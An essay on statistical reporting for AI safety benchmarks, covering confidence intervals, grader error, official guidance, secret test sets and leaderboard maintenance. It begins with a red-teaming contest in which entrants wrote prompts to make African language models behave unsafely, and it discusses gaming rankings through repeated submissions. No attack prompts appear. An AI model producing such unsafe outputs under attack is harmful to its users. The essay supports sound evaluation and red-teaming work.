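Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) gives the rules of a contest held on its competition platform in March and April 2026. Entrants wrote prompts that made African language models behave unsafely. The five prizes ranged from $2,000 to $400, with ties going to the earlier submission. Teams could submit 5 times a day and 50 times in all. The public leaderboard's share of the test data is 30% in one passage of the rules and 20% in another.

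Suppose a detector contest with 100 transcripts, 30 of them public, used Zindi's submission limits. An entrant who submitted 49 random labellings and then their majority vote would score about 85% on the public part. With only the daily limit, the entrant could make 155 submissions over the 31 days, and the majority vote would score about 96%. With a total cap of ten, it would score 67%. Zindi's total cap is therefore useful but too high for a test set this small.

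The actual contest scored the attacks themselves, so it had no fixed answers to guess. meganomaly (2026) announced the method for Zindi in *Final Scores Are Live*. Several language models graded each attack on a 20-point scale, and the organisers checked whether the attacks worked repeatedly. The final score was 55% quality, 20% diversity, 15% reproducibility and 10% effort.

The contest's organisers removed near-duplicate attacks and counted only one submission per team, so teams couldn't climb the ranking just by uploading more. But the rules page listed six criteria without weights, and effort was not one of them. The scoring system also automatically picked each team's strongest submission. If it used the same grades as the final ranking, teams with many versions had more chances of a lucky grade.

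The announcement gives no confidence intervals or tiers, although first and second prize were $700 apart. The organisers could have calculated them by resampling each team's attacks and recomputing the scores, since the 320 participants submitted 42,329 attacks, or about 130 each. This would have shown how likely the top five places were to change. The intervals would also have to account for the choice of graders, which this resampling does not cover.

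### What benchmarks report now

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the research literature and found that statistical testing was rare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of these papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 2025 review covers articles published between 2018 and 2024 and may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the share could differ for today's leaderboards.

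Several well-known agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld, report scores without formal intervals, according to *FlyAOC* (2026), which suggests that the reason is the expense of running agents. That expense explains why repeated runs are few, but organizers can use existing results to compute an interval that accounts for the choice of tasks.

Missing details about the test conditions also make scores hard to compare. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four papers on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models. The sample is small, but it includes some papers that many later ones rely on.

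A published confidence interval may cover only part of the error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three language models graded 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders' average scores accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. In the paper's safety and ideology examples, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included such sources of error.

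Those figures apply to a single score that is meant to hold for other graders. On a leaderboard where the same graders mark every entry, a harsh grader lowers all the scores, so much of the error cancels when entries are compared. Error from a grader who favours some entries does not cancel. Organisers should therefore state whether the intervals in a results table account for variation across examples, graders, prompts or repeated runs.

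### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft voluntary guide to evaluating language models. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that go beyond what a benchmark tests.

In February, NIST published a second document on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A paper should state which accuracy it reports.

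*Best Practice* (2026) comes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU. It recommends measures of uncertainty, power analysis, version numbers and complete logs. It also suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the examples for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, which would be harmful on a small test set. With 100 transcripts, this leaves 20 to 30 for the final score, and A's accuracy on 25 would have a standard error of 0.07. A footnote adds that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more than these percentages, so small contests can reasonably reverse the split.

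*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It then suggests that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, because the intervals overlap. That conclusion is right, since a lead of four can never be significant on the exact paired test, but overlap is a poor way to test for a difference.

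### A results row and a sentence

A results table for A and B could look like this:

| Entry | TP / FP / FN | F1 (95% interval) | Difference from the leader (paired 95% interval) | Possible places | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 43 / 7 / 7 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.92) | – | 1–2 | 1 |
| Detector B | 43 / 8 / 7 | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.91) | −0.01 (−0.09 to +0.07) | 1–2 | 1 |

The caption should give the version of the benchmark, the number of harmful and harmless transcripts, the number of runs and the method behind each interval. In a paper, the same result takes one sentence:

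*On version 1.0 of the test set (50 harmful and 50 harmless transcripts, one run each), A had an F1 of 0.86 and B of 0.85, a difference of 0.01 (paired 95% bootstrap interval −0.07 to +0.09), so we can't tell which is better on similar transcripts.*

*PaperCritic* (2026), which trains a model to find flaws in scientific papers, has a table much like this one. On 100 test papers, its model has a macro-F1 of 45.1% (interval 39.2% to 50.8%). It leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5.8 points (−0.8 to +12.6) and Claude Opus 5 by 6.0 points (+0.3 to +11.8). The intervals make it clear that neither lead is secure. They aren't adjusted for the table's five comparisons, and the lead over Claude Opus 5 would no longer be significant if they were.

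Some people object that intervals confuse readers, and there is evidence for this. Arawjo explains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that many AI companies draw error bars that extend one standard error in each direction. These bars cover the true score only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat them as nearly certain to contain it. Many bars have no label. Readers also treat values just outside a bar as if they were impossible.

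Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, preferably with bars that fade out gradually. In 2014, Correll and Gleicher found in experiments that people drew more accurate conclusions from such plots. For a leaderboard, tiers may help even more, since a reader who ignores every interval can still see that A and B are both in tier 1. Adding intervals and tiers takes little extra work. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes an evalstats function that takes a spreadsheet of results and returns adjusted intervals for each pair and bands that mark ties.

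### Keeping a benchmark up to date

A standing benchmark has no closing date, so its maintainers also have to deal with wrong labels, examples that have leaked into training data, and new entries that keep arriving.

Maintainers should number every version and never rank scores from different versions together. The International Network's document suggests three-part numbers, in which the first part changes with the design, the second with additions and the third with bug fixes. Correcting one label can put B ahead of A, even though it might look like a bug fix, so it is safer to treat any change that affects scores as a new version for ranking purposes. If the maintainers store every entry's answers, they can rescore the whole table in minutes and publish the old and new scores side by side.

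Fresh examples are more expensive because they need new labels and the maintainers have to run the old entries again, which is impossible if a company has withdrawn its model. A reasonable compromise is to add a batch once a year, run the leading entries on it, run a few fixed baselines to show whether the new examples are harder, and report those results separately.

Maintainers can let the top-scoring entry claim first place with any lead but require a minimum lead for "state of the art". On SWE-bench Verified, the median rise in the top score during 2025 was 0.8 points, less than the correction for luck that Xu and colleagues calculated for the leaders. The table gives approximate minimum leads in accuracy for entries that disagree on 15% of examples, as A and B do.

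| Examples | One challenger | Best of twenty challengers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for twenty attempts to beat the leader. On 100 examples, the exact test requires slightly more than these figures. A strict minimum will hide some real progress, because several true gains of 0.01 can add up even if none of them passes on its own. Maintainers can partly offset this by also comparing each new leader with the best entry from a year earlier.

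### When the examples must stay secret

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per example and one column per entry, showing which answers were right. Anyone can then run paired tests, recompute the tiers or look for wrong labels. But if the test set is still in use, this file reveals the labels, because entrants know their own answers and can see which were right. Shuffling the rows doesn't fully prevent this, because a team with several entries can match many rows to transcripts by the pattern of its answers.

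A safe substitute for most purposes is a table showing, for each pair of entries, how many transcripts each got right that the other got wrong, with harmful and harmless transcripts counted separately. For A and B, the table would show four each on the harmful transcripts, and four for A and three for B on the harmless ones. With these counts and each entry's confusion matrix, readers can run McNemar's test and compute an interval for the difference in F1. They can't correct for related examples, so the maintainers have to publish clustered standard errors themselves. The counts can also leak a little about the test set if a team enters near-identical versions, so the maintainers should publish them for only one entry per team.

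ISED advises evaluators to withhold hazardous examples but describe how they built and checked the dataset, perhaps with some harmless synthetic examples. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls, and developers may need the details of their own model's failures.

AILuminate is the most developed example of a secret safety benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes version 1.1, which scores chatbots on 12,000 hidden prompts per language and gives one of five grades instead of a rank. A chatbot is graded "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the rules. The other four grades, down to "Poor", depend on how its rate of rule-breaking responses compares with a reference system's. Developers can't see which prompts their chatbot failed.

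MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who states a grade to name the system, the language, the benchmark version and the date they looked it up. The guidelines allow comparisons only between results from the same version and language. Most leaderboards would benefit from copying these rules, which take almost no effort to adopt.

The grades work like tiers, but with fixed boundaries that don't depend on the uncertainty in the scores. On 12,000 prompts, 0.1% is 12 responses. A chatbot whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would have fewer than 12 failures, and so get the top grade, slightly less than half the time. For a chatbot with 12 failures, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.17%. MLCommons acknowledges uncertainty from the choice of prompts, the grading and the chatbots' varying answers, but its example sentence for citing a grade includes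 no interval. Adding one would show readers when a chatbot is close to a boundary.

Secrecy also makes results harder to check. MLCommons forbids anyone to publish results from its practice tests, so an outsider who got a very different result couldn't report it. The rule protects developers from misleading unofficial scores, but it leaves readers dependent on the organisation that runs the test.

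One remedy is for a neutral body to hold the data and do the scoring. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, a US agency, started such a programme in July 2026. Researchers contribute datasets that developers never see, and NIST runs the models on them. A smaller benchmark could give its data to one outside statistician, who would recompute the table and approve it. The public can't find wrong labels under either arrangement, so the maintainers should still release old examples when they retire them, unless the content is hazardous.

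### When a noisy ranking is good enough

A raw ranking is often good enough for a decision that is easy to reverse. A company that has to install either A or B today, at the same price, should install A. If nothing else is known about the two detectors, A has about a 60% chance of being the more accurate one. Choosing A loses about 0.01 in accuracy on average compared with always choosing the more accurate detector, and choosing B loses about 0.02.

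The same goes for shortlists. A team that picks the top five of twenty detectors for a longer trial may leave out a good one, but the trial will correct most errors in how those five were ranked. A student contest with a small prize doesn't need a run-off either, as long as the organisers don't present the winner as the best detector.

Ranking errors matter more when a government uses the ranking to choose a product, or when a developer cites first place as evidence that a system is safe. A buyer who needs a detector that catches at least 90% of attacks should test for that directly, because even the best detector in a competition may catch fewer. Detector A caught 43 of 50 harmful transcripts, so the 95% interval for its recall runs from 0.74 to 0.93, which is too wide to show whether it meets the 90% requirement.
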